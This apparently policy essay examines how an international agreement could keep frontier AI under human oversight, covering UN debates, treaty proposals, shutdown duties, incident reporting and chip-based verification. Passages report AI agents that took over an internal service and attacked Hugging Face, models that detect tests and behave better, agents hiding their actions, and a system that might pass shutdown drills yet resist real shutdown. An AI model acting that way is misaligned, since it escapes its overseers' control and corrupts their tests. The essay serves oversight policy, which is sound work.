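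For frontier AI, a joint statement of principle would be a useful start, since it would commit the two countries that matter most. It would be harder to keep than the nuclear statement, because companies would have to exercise control thousands of times a day and have a commercial reason to delegate more of it to machines each year.

### Oversight and broader AI governance

One can separate human oversight from the rest of AI governance by asking whether a problem would remain if the people running the system fully understood it and could stop it at any moment. If it would, oversight is at best a partial remedy.

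A data centre that strains a town's water supply passes this test, because its operators know what it is doing and want it to continue. Using AI to make sexual images of real children also passes. The Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their pictures manipulated this way. The person using the app has complete control over it, so the remedies are criminal law and rules for the companies that offer such apps.

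Chatbots that encourage a user's despair are harder to classify. Their developers do not intend this, and a person reading the conversation would probably step in. But over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Nobody can monitor all their conversations, and most users would not want that, so protection has to come mainly from how developers design and test the product. Discrimination is also hard to classify. Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard for fundamental rights, but the professionals overseeing a biased system in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not prevent it from discriminating.

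| Field | Aim | Who mainly has to act | Typical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Keep people able to understand, correct and stop AI systems | Developers and operators | Monitoring, stop functions, incident reports, drills |
| Access | Let more people and countries use AI | Governments, lenders, technology companies | Internet connections, cheaper computing, models in more languages |
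| Capacity building | Let more countries build, test and regulate AI | Governments, universities, the UN | Training, funding, shared research centres |
| Discrimination | Treat people fairly | Developers, employers, banks, public agencies | Tests on different groups, a right to appeal |
| Privacy | Limit the collection and use of personal data | Anyone who holds the data | Data protection law, regulators |
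| Children | Prevent abuse and manipulation | Makers of chatbots, apps and toys | Safer design, age checks, criminal law |
| Energy and environment | Reduce the use of power, water and minerals | Data centre operators, chip makers | Common reporting standards, efficiency rules |

### Human control on the UN's agenda

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) lists human oversight among the meeting's themes, alongside the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries and international cooperation. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for wider access and put children's safety first among the aims of any future agreement.

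The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Human oversight also ranked high. Governments would have to negotiate and ratify an oversight agreement, but most of them have more urgent priorities.

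Their priorities are reasonable. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Most countries also lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. McNeil argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026) that the UN has approached AI mainly as a matter of economic development since 2019 and treats its worldwide spread as inevitable. He fears that this will make poorer countries more dependent on a few foreign companies. The newest UN initiative, a commission of more than 40 heads of state, officials and executives that began work after the Dialogue, fits his description. It is meant to expand access, build trust and narrow digital divides, but not to regulate (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026).

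The Panel's preliminary report, published just before the Dialogue, gives a rough measure of how much of the agenda concerns human control. One of its eight main findings, that AI agents need a different kind of governance from models that only answer questions, is directly about human control. Another is relevant because evaluators cannot rely on their tests if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Four concern who builds AI, who has it and what they need to benefit from it, and the other two concern disinformation and human rights.

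The Panel's leaders give control more importance than the number of findings about it suggests. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, summed up the report in three points, the last being that "control is not guaranteed", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

In July the Panel had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among the likely subjects of its shorter briefs, but it devoted the first one, on September 21, to the Hugging Face attack. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. The Panel's other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said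 that all three had come together in a real system.

The Panel thinks that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide their actions, and that a local failure could spread across borders, though it does not predict a severe loss of control. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a term the UN normally uses for war and peace. But the General Assembly has limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI, so neither can examine what happens if an army loses control of an agent.

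The broader agenda can support oversight, because a country that has trained its own specialists can check a developer's claims and notice sooner when a foreign agent is attacking its hospitals. Funding capacity building would therefore improve an oversight agreement as well as win votes for it.

The two agendas conflict over open-weight models. The Panel lists two advantages of these models for countries that cannot build their own, which are that sensitive data can stay at home and that the developer cannot revoke access. The second advantage also puts the models beyond the reach of a shutdown order. In June, foreign companies lost access to Fable 5 within hours because of a decision in Washington, which gives their governments a good reason to prefer a model that nobody abroad can switch off.

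## What an international oversight agreement would contain

An agreement to keep people in charge of advanced AI would have to specify which systems it covers, what each government must do domestically, what it prohibits for everyone, and what happens when a system escapes control or a state breaks the rules. Scientists, campaigners and researchers have proposed answers to most of these questions. Some would permit advanced AI under supervision, while others would ban systems they believe nobody could supervise.

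### The main proposals

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its website lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. The closest they came was a September statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that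 the statement binds nobody and specifies no thresholds. On November 24, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would move the target to late 2027.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had already suggested limits that an agreement might set. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. They also said that no system should be able to mislead its developers or regulators about whether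 it could do these things. In a later statement from Venice, participants asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies.

Two proposals look more like treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) outlines a conditional treaty that would permit development above a compute threshold under strict oversight. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI provide a full draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

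Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a ban. His essay *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in Persuasion in the summer of 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would allow under oversight | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
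| Red lines campaign | Unacceptable risks, which governments would define | Not specified | Public appeal |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Five kinds of dangerous behaviour or ability | Systems whose developers can show they are safe | Statements by scientists |
| Conditional treaty | Development that safety institutes find too risky | Other development above a compute threshold | Outline of a treaty |
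| Draft superintelligence agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Full treaty text |
| Miotti's prohibition | Any development of superintelligence | Not specified | Opinion essays |

### Which systems it covers

Negotiators could define the systems an agreement covers by their training compute, capabilities, or uses.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement limits training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. They would prefer to limit capability, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

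The draft would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to perform 10²² operations and would take about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a forbidden training run on unmonitored hardware would be very slow.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

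Any compute threshold also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years. A single discovery can speed up the decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

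Capability is closer to what people fear, and a capability test can catch a small but dangerous model. However, governments would have to agree on the tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A model can also be tested only after it is built, which is too late if the aim is to prevent its development.

The argument for regulating uses of AI is that it leaves developers free to experiment. Carnegie Endowment (2025) responds that such rules can be at least as burdensome as rules for models. They can also miss agents that a company is only testing.

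An oversight agreement could use compute to decide which models to examine, and capability tests to decide how strict the duties should be. The compute threshold could be low, because a harmless model above it would face some monitoring but not a ban. The agreement should cover models in training and models that a company uses only internally. It should also cover governments' own systems, as the superintelligence draft's rules on training do. Otherwise a state could avoid the rules by moving a project from a company to a ministry.

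### What each state must secure at home

A treaty can require a result and let each government choose how to achieve it, or it can list the measures that governments must take. For example, it could require governments to ensure that people can stop every AI system the treaty covers. That duty would suit countries with different legal systems and remain valid as technology changed, but each government would judge its own success and could claim compliance without testing any systems. Outsiders can check specific measures more easily, though negotiators would have to agree on each one and keep the list current.

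In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests national rules such as risk assessments, prior approval and reports on data centre use, which an international agency would harmonise and monitor. The conditional treaty would require audits of models, information security and company governance. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, calls for licences both before development and before release.

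An oversight treaty should require each state to have a law that makes developers maintain a tested shutdown capability and lets an official order its use, because an audit or a licence alone does not give anyone the means to stop a running system. The treaty could also set a standard that outsiders can measure, such as halting every agent running on a chosen model within an hour in an unannounced drill. A much shorter limit might force developers to automate the shutdown decision, which would increase false alarms.

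A country's duties should depend on which parts of the AI industry it hosts. A country with a frontier developer needs all the duties. One that only hosts large data centres mainly needs the power to cut off a customer, and staff who can use that power at night. Most others need little more than an office that receives warnings and passes them on. These tiers would make the agreement affordable for poorer countries, but a country would have to take on the full duties as soon as a frontier developer moved there. Otherwise, companies could move to wherever the rules were lightest.

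### What nobody may do

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. This presumption makes the ban enforceable, but it would also apply to a hospital that trained a diagnostic model over the limits without first getting a medical exemption.

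The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips, which would make the compute limits useless. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They expect the restriction to have negligible effects outside AI, but efficiency research also makes harmless AI cheaper and reduces its electricity use. Aguirre makes a narrower demand for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement.

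The Beijing statement instead describes what no AI system should do. But a treaty cannot bind a model, so lawyers would have to turn each prohibition into a duty for the people responsible. If the rule were that no system may carry out a cyberattack, the United States would have broken it in July, although nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack on Hugging Face. A government in that position has a reason to keep the attack secret. A better rule would require a developer to stop running a system once the developer has evidence that it is doing something prohibited, and would require the government to intervene if the developer does not stop.

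Governments could also forbid anyone to operate a covered system that they cannot stop. This rule needs no definition of superintelligence, and drills can test compliance. But a drill shows only that people can stop the current system under the drill's conditions. A far more capable system might let people stop it in every drill but resist when a shutdown was actually needed.

### Supervision or prohibition

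The case for a ban starts from that weakness. In his essay, Miotti argues that developers grow AI systems from data without understanding how they work, that capabilities are improving much faster than methods of control, and that no technical solution is in sight for controlling systems vastly more capable than people. He adds that even if one company found a solution, another could rush ahead without it. He concludes that states should prohibit superintelligence because supervision would fail.

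The argument is most convincing about uncertainty, because if developers can't predict what a training run will produce, a regulator who approves the run can't either. Scher and colleagues add that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, since afterwards they would have to control every computer that could run it. Most safety rules improve as people learn from accidents, but if the first failure were fatal, nobody could learn from it.

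The claim that supervision must fail has much weaker support. OpenAI did regain control of its agents in July. Nobody has evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has built it. It might escape any supervision, or people might be able to supervise it with the help of simpler AI they trust. Scher and colleagues call relying on the second possibility an irresponsible gamble, since early systems might be neither trustworthy nor capable enough.

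A ban can also fail if someone breaks it. Suppose an oversight agreement allows 50 training runs, each with an independent 1% chance of producing a system that permanently escapes control. The chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the risk per run is 0.1%, the total falls to about 5%. If a ban left a 20% chance that a secret project would cause the same disaster, it would be safer than supervision at the 1% risk per run but more dangerous at 0.1%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The choice between a ban and supervision depends on how well supervisors can detect danger before each run and how likely a ban is to hold.

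Membership matters because a ban that only some countries join could leave the least cautious developer in the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. A partial oversight agreement does less damage because its members can keep developing AI.

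A ban also has greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed ban would give up beneficial uses of AI and America's lead in the field, and that governments could abuse the monitoring powers it gives them over researchers and central data centres. They reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This comparison is fair only if somebody is likely to build a superintelligence that obeys them. If that is unlikely or far off, the ban would be certain to bring surveillance, while its benefit would be speculative.

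The conditional treaty could combine the two. It permits development by default, but a network of national AI safety institutes could pause any project whose risks were unacceptable. Negotiators could make it stricter by requiring developers to show, before each larger training run, how they would supervise and stop the resulting system. The treaty would then in effect ban superintelligence until someone could show this, at which point governments could allow it without negotiating a new treaty. This seems to me the better design, provided that the people who judge the evidence do not work for a government that hopes to win the race.

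### Who sets the rules

The best-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. According to Klein and Patrick (2024), OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence" in 2023. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the same comparison when he and Finland's president launched the leaders' call.

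The comparison with the IAEA can mislead people about what the agency does. Its inspectors mainly check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. If the agency finds a serious breach, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council. National regulators license reactors and can order an operator to close one.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards, and national regulators apply them to airlines and aircraft. ICAO audits the regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a similar system for AI, in which an international organisation would certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries could refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries.

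| Function | Nuclear inspection | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Each state agrees inspection terms with the IAEA | ICAO's council adopts standards, and states must declare where they differ |
| Checking operators | IAEA inspectors check nuclear material, and national regulators check safety | National regulators |
| Checking governments | The IAEA | ICAO, through audits |
| Stopping a dangerous operator | National regulators | National regulators, while other states can refuse entry to its aircraft |
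| Dealing with a state that breaks the rules | A report to the UN Security Council | Publicity, and restrictions by other states |

The aviation model suits an agreement that permits AI under supervision. It relies on national regulators who know their own companies, and a state that neglects its duties loses access to other countries' markets. It would work poorly for a ban, because one hidden project could defeat the ban even if every other country had an excellent regulator. Nuclear inspection suits a ban better because it is designed to catch cheating. Nuclear inspectors can count uranium, but an AI inspectorate would probably have to count chips, because anyone can copy a model's weights in secret.

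Aviation standards took decades to develop, but a commentator in UN Today thinks there will be "a few years at best" for frontier AI. The commentator considers a comprehensive treaty unrealistic and would start with agreement among major powers on thresholds, evaluation standards and incident reports. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare regimes based on non-proliferation, on verification and on an international monopoly, and conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible.

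Whoever sets the standards must be able to change them quickly. The superintelligence draft schedules a review conference every three years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold between conferences. The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the agreement's executive council approves it.

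The council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. These countries have the most capable AI, and two governments can act faster than 190. But every other country would live under rules made by two rivals, and either rival could block a rule that hurt its own companies. At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), two-thirds of the council can adopt a standard, which takes effect unless a majority of member states object. An AI agreement could instead use this procedure for technical standards and require consensus only for new duties.

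### Reporting incidents

The leaders' call asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. Nuclear law offers a precedent. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, states adopted a convention that requires a government to warn other countries of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

A similar rule for AI would have to cover near misses. When OpenAI found on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service, the agents had not yet harmed anyone abroad, so a duty limited to cross-border damage would not have applied, even though a report could have helped other countries prepare. But if the rule covered every minor fault, governments would receive more reports than they could read. It could reasonably require a report whenever a covered system escapes its restrictions, takes over a monitoring tool or gains access to an outside network without permission.

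The victim of an attack by AI agents may discover it before the agents' developer does, as Hugging Face did. The victim's government should then be able to send a description of the attack to every member, and each member should have to ask its developers whether the agents are theirs.

Detailed reports can show attackers which weaknesses to exploit. Governments could send all members a short notice within 24 hours and give the technical details only to those that need them for defence. A report should not count as an admission of fault, because a government that expects punishment will delay reporting until it is certain, and by then the warning may be useless.

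### A joint emergency stop

Governments could organise a joint emergency stop in several ways. They could promise to use their own shutdown powers when another member asks. They could give an international body the power to issue orders. Or they could commit only to meeting when a model crosses a threshold, which is roughly what the leaders' call describes.

Under the superintelligence draft, the technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. This emergency power does not cover agents already at work, and either member of the council could veto a pause, including the member whose company was responsible. The conditional treaty gives its network of safety institutes the power to pause, but also only over development.

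The most realistic way to stop an AI system during an attack is probably to give states a duty to respond. A state that received credible evidence against a system would have to halt or isolate it within a few hours, or explain in writing why not. A halt would end after 72 hours unless the state's own authorities extended it. A meeting of states would be much too slow for an attack that lasts three days. An international order that nobody could veto would be faster, but few governments would let a foreign official switch off systems on which their hospitals and armies depend.

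Rivals could abuse such requests to interrupt each other's businesses. The agreement could discourage this by requiring technical evidence with each request and by making a state pay for the damage if an independent panel later found that it had made the request in bad faith. Even with a duty to respond, the state where the system runs makes the final decision. If that state refuses, the others can only defend their own networks and impose penalties.

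### Penalties and withdrawal

The lightest penalty is publicity, which is easy to impose but may not sway a government that believes it is winning a race. Losing access to chips or markets is a stronger penalty. Belfield would back his agency with a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips, and Aguirre would exclude companies from markets if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. A country that makes its own chips and has a large home market could withstand these measures far better than a small country could.

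MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a longer series of enforcement steps in the superintelligence draft. A state accused of a violation has five days to respond. If the council confirms the violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. In an extreme case, members may carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on a site that is developing superintelligence. The council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

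An oversight agreement should not include a clause allowing force, since a late audit or a failed drill could never justify an attack. Defenders of such a clause can say that a state that fears extinction may attack anyway, and that written limits would make the attack narrower and more predictable. But the United States and China can both veto Security Council decisions, so the council's review could never condemn either of them. Both also have nuclear weapons, and each might use the clause to justify striking the other's data centres on disputed evidence.

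Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate. He argues that the EU and the United States could restrain developers now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that governments don't have to wait, but existing law punishes a developer after an attack and does little to help a country whose own law doesn't reach the developer.

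Every agreement also needs rules for leaving. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires only three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The superintelligence draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the other members may act to ensure that the departing state doesn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence. This closes a loophole in which a state builds up its data centres as a member and then leaves. The rule may also deter states from joining, and it would be difficult to make the United States or China hand over its chips.

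Withdrawal from an oversight agreement is less dangerous because members never gave up their AI. Six months' notice might be enough if a departing state lost access to shared chips and markets and still had to warn others about incidents for several years.

### A sample clause

The central duty might read:

> Each Party shall ensure that every advanced AI system developed or operated within its jurisdiction is under effective human oversight at all times, so that identified people can understand its behaviour, intervene in its operation and stop it promptly and safely.

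Few governments would object to the general idea. They would argue about almost every phrase:

| Words | What the dispute would be about |
|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | Does a state break the agreement whenever a system escapes, or only if it failed to take reasonable precautions? |
| "advanced AI system" | Does compute or capability decide, and who updates the threshold? |
| "developed or operated" | Does the duty cover models in training and in internal tests? |
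| "within its jurisdiction" | Is the responsible state the home of the company, the data centre or the staff? |
| "at all times" | May armed forces or intelligence agencies suspend oversight? |
| "understand its behaviour" | Must people know why a system acts, or only what it is doing? |
| "promptly" | Does this mean seconds, minutes or hours? |
| "safe stop" | Who decides whether stopping is safe for the people who depend on the system? |

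Governments would probably try to replace "shall ensure" with "shall take appropriate measures to ensure". The softer wording is fairer to a state whose developer deceived it, but it lets a government defend almost any failure by pointing to the measures it took. Negotiators could keep the strong wording for duties that a state can fully control, such as having a law and an official with the power to act, and use the softer wording for duties that depend on how AI systems behave.

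Jurisdiction is difficult because one project can involve several countries. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Their draft holds all three states responsible for restricted research of this kind. An oversight clause could do the same, but it should name one state to lead in an emergency, because otherwise each may wait for the others. The state that hosts the computers is the natural choice, since it can cut them off.

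The agreement's effect could depend on how it defines "understand". Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. If the clause required people to understand why a system acts as it does, no frontier model would meet that requirement, and the agreement would become a ban that nobody had voted for. OpenAI might have complied in July with a clause that required only a record of the system's actions, because it had the transcripts, though nobody had grasped what they meant. A better wording would require people to "understand enough of its behaviour, in time, to recognise when they must stop it". A drill with planted violations could test whether people meet this standard.

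## Checking whether countries comply

A state that promised to keep its AI systems under human oversight would want evidence that its rivals were doing the same. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and the Chinese account of the summit affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Such exchanges would not show either government whether the other follows the practices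 it describes.

Most research on verification concerns compute, because AI chips are bulky physical objects, while code and data fit on a disk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm: a country has no large hidden collection of chips, it has accounted for all the work its known chips do, that account is true, and the work obeys the rules. A country can cheat by getting past any one of these checks, so a scheme is roughly as reliable as its weakest check.

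| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where a country says its chips are | Whatever the country leaves out | Slightly | Only as a proposal |
| Tracing chip sales | Who owns new chips | Old chips, smuggling, secret resale | Moderately, mainly for chip makers | In part, through public records |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is doing | Slightly, and needs no permission | Yes |
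| Electricity records | Heavy, steady power use | Small sites, and the difference between AI and other industry | Moderately | The records do, but inspectors have no general access |
| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips | What the chips did before the visit | Very | For weapons and nuclear sites |
| Training records | How a developer trained a declared model | Training on undeclared chips | Very, unless encrypted | The records do, but reliable checks do not |
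| Controls in the hardware | What a chip is doing | Older chips, and skilled tampering | Very | In early versions |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans and cover-ups of any kind | Small, loyal teams | Moderately | In other fields |

### Finding the chips

Verification would begin with declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a rule under which states would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, and of the machines that make such chips. A declaration proves little by itself, but inspectors can check it against what they find. If they find 500 undeclared chips in a warehouse, that is a violation regardless of what the chips were used for.

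Inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records, because very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print their circuits, and that three firms supply the high-speed memory. Inspectors at these factories could register each chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

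This would work much better for new chips than for old ones. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

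Governments could use satellite images to look for hidden data centres, but smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for a 2,000-square-metre building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container that has no distinctive features on the outside. In a test of one computer program that detects data centres in satellite images, the program found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level.

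Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy power day and night, as AI data centres do. A site with 100 chips uses about as much as a mid-sized business, which is too little to stand out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates power monitoring highly for treaties because it resembles the environmental sampling that nuclear inspectors do. But a government can give an innocent explanation for high electricity use much more easily than for traces of enriched uranium.

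These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might be able to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they rely on public research and intelligence agencies may be better at detecting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of relying on finding rogue data centres.

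### Inspecting a known data centre

On-site inspectors would count chips and check their serial numbers against the declaration. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as a precedent an arms control treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured visits to count specific hardware. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA's methods one by one for similar lessons. The agency's inspectors compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, and Scher and colleagues note that the agency increasingly supplements visits with round-the-clock surveillance.

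Counting chips does not show what they are used for, since a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out afterwards. Software built into each chip would pause it at random moments, about once every ten days, and save a hash of the model weights held in its memory. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code.

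The developer would have to keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. For each hash of a model's weights, the developer would hand over the transcript of the run said to have produced them, and the two sides would securely rerun parts of that training to check the transcript. If it was genuine, inspectors could use it to determine how much compute the run used and whether the run broke the rules.

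Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Shavit considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. With today's 20.2 million chips, the same calculation gives roughly 470 inspectors. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives about ten times as many inspectors, because such a run leaves traces on fewer chips.

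The method still has serious gaps. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell that work apart from training. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and the method does little about copies of a trained model's weights.

Other controls would check the chips' work as it happens. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside a chip that could log its activity. These logs would give the clearest view, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Inspectors could instead attach devices that sample the data passing between chips or measure power use. If a declared task should take ten days and the chips ran at full power for fifteen, the developer would have to explain the other five. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything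 that enters and leaves a cluster, but does not cover undeclared chips.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade these technical controls until researchers make substantial progress. As a crude fallback, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires owners to turn off their chips if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

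Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner because they need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. A government hiding a project of that size would need all those people to stay silent, along with builders and suppliers. Regular private meetings with inspectors would give them a chance to speak, and interviews could expose contradictions between the accounts of people trying to keep the secret. But a government could use a small team that it vetted and monitored, and such a team would be easier to assemble if AI did more of the engineering.

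### How small a site inspectors must find

The size of the smallest dangerous site depends on simple arithmetic. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of this capacity. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, then takes

10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds of work for one chip,

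or about 29,000 days. Sixteen chips, the most that the draft allows at an unmonitored site, would need about five years, or two if they somehow ran at full capacity throughout.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
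| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellites can usually find an undisguised site with 10,000 chips, so they would be useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. They would help very little with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a state could break in a month with 1,000 chips and supermarket-style cooling, or in less than ten months with a single container of chips. To be sure that no hidden site could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run within a year, inspectors would have to find every site with about 80 chips or more.

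They would also have to count chips almost perfectly. If they accounted for 99.9% of the world's chips, about 20,000 would still be missing, enough to fill 200 containers of 100 chips each. A million unaccounted-for chips running together would perform 10²⁴ operations in 42 minutes. The compute ceiling therefore largely determines whether verification is feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten found ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in four published proposals. A higher ceiling is much easier to enforce, but it permits more capable models.

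Better algorithms make the search harder each year. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now will need a ninth of that in two years. A hundred chips could then train it in 32 days, and the sixteen chips at an unmonitored site could train it in under seven months. To prevent anyone from secretly training the model within a year, inspectors would have to find sites with as few as nine chips. Faster chips would reduce that number further.

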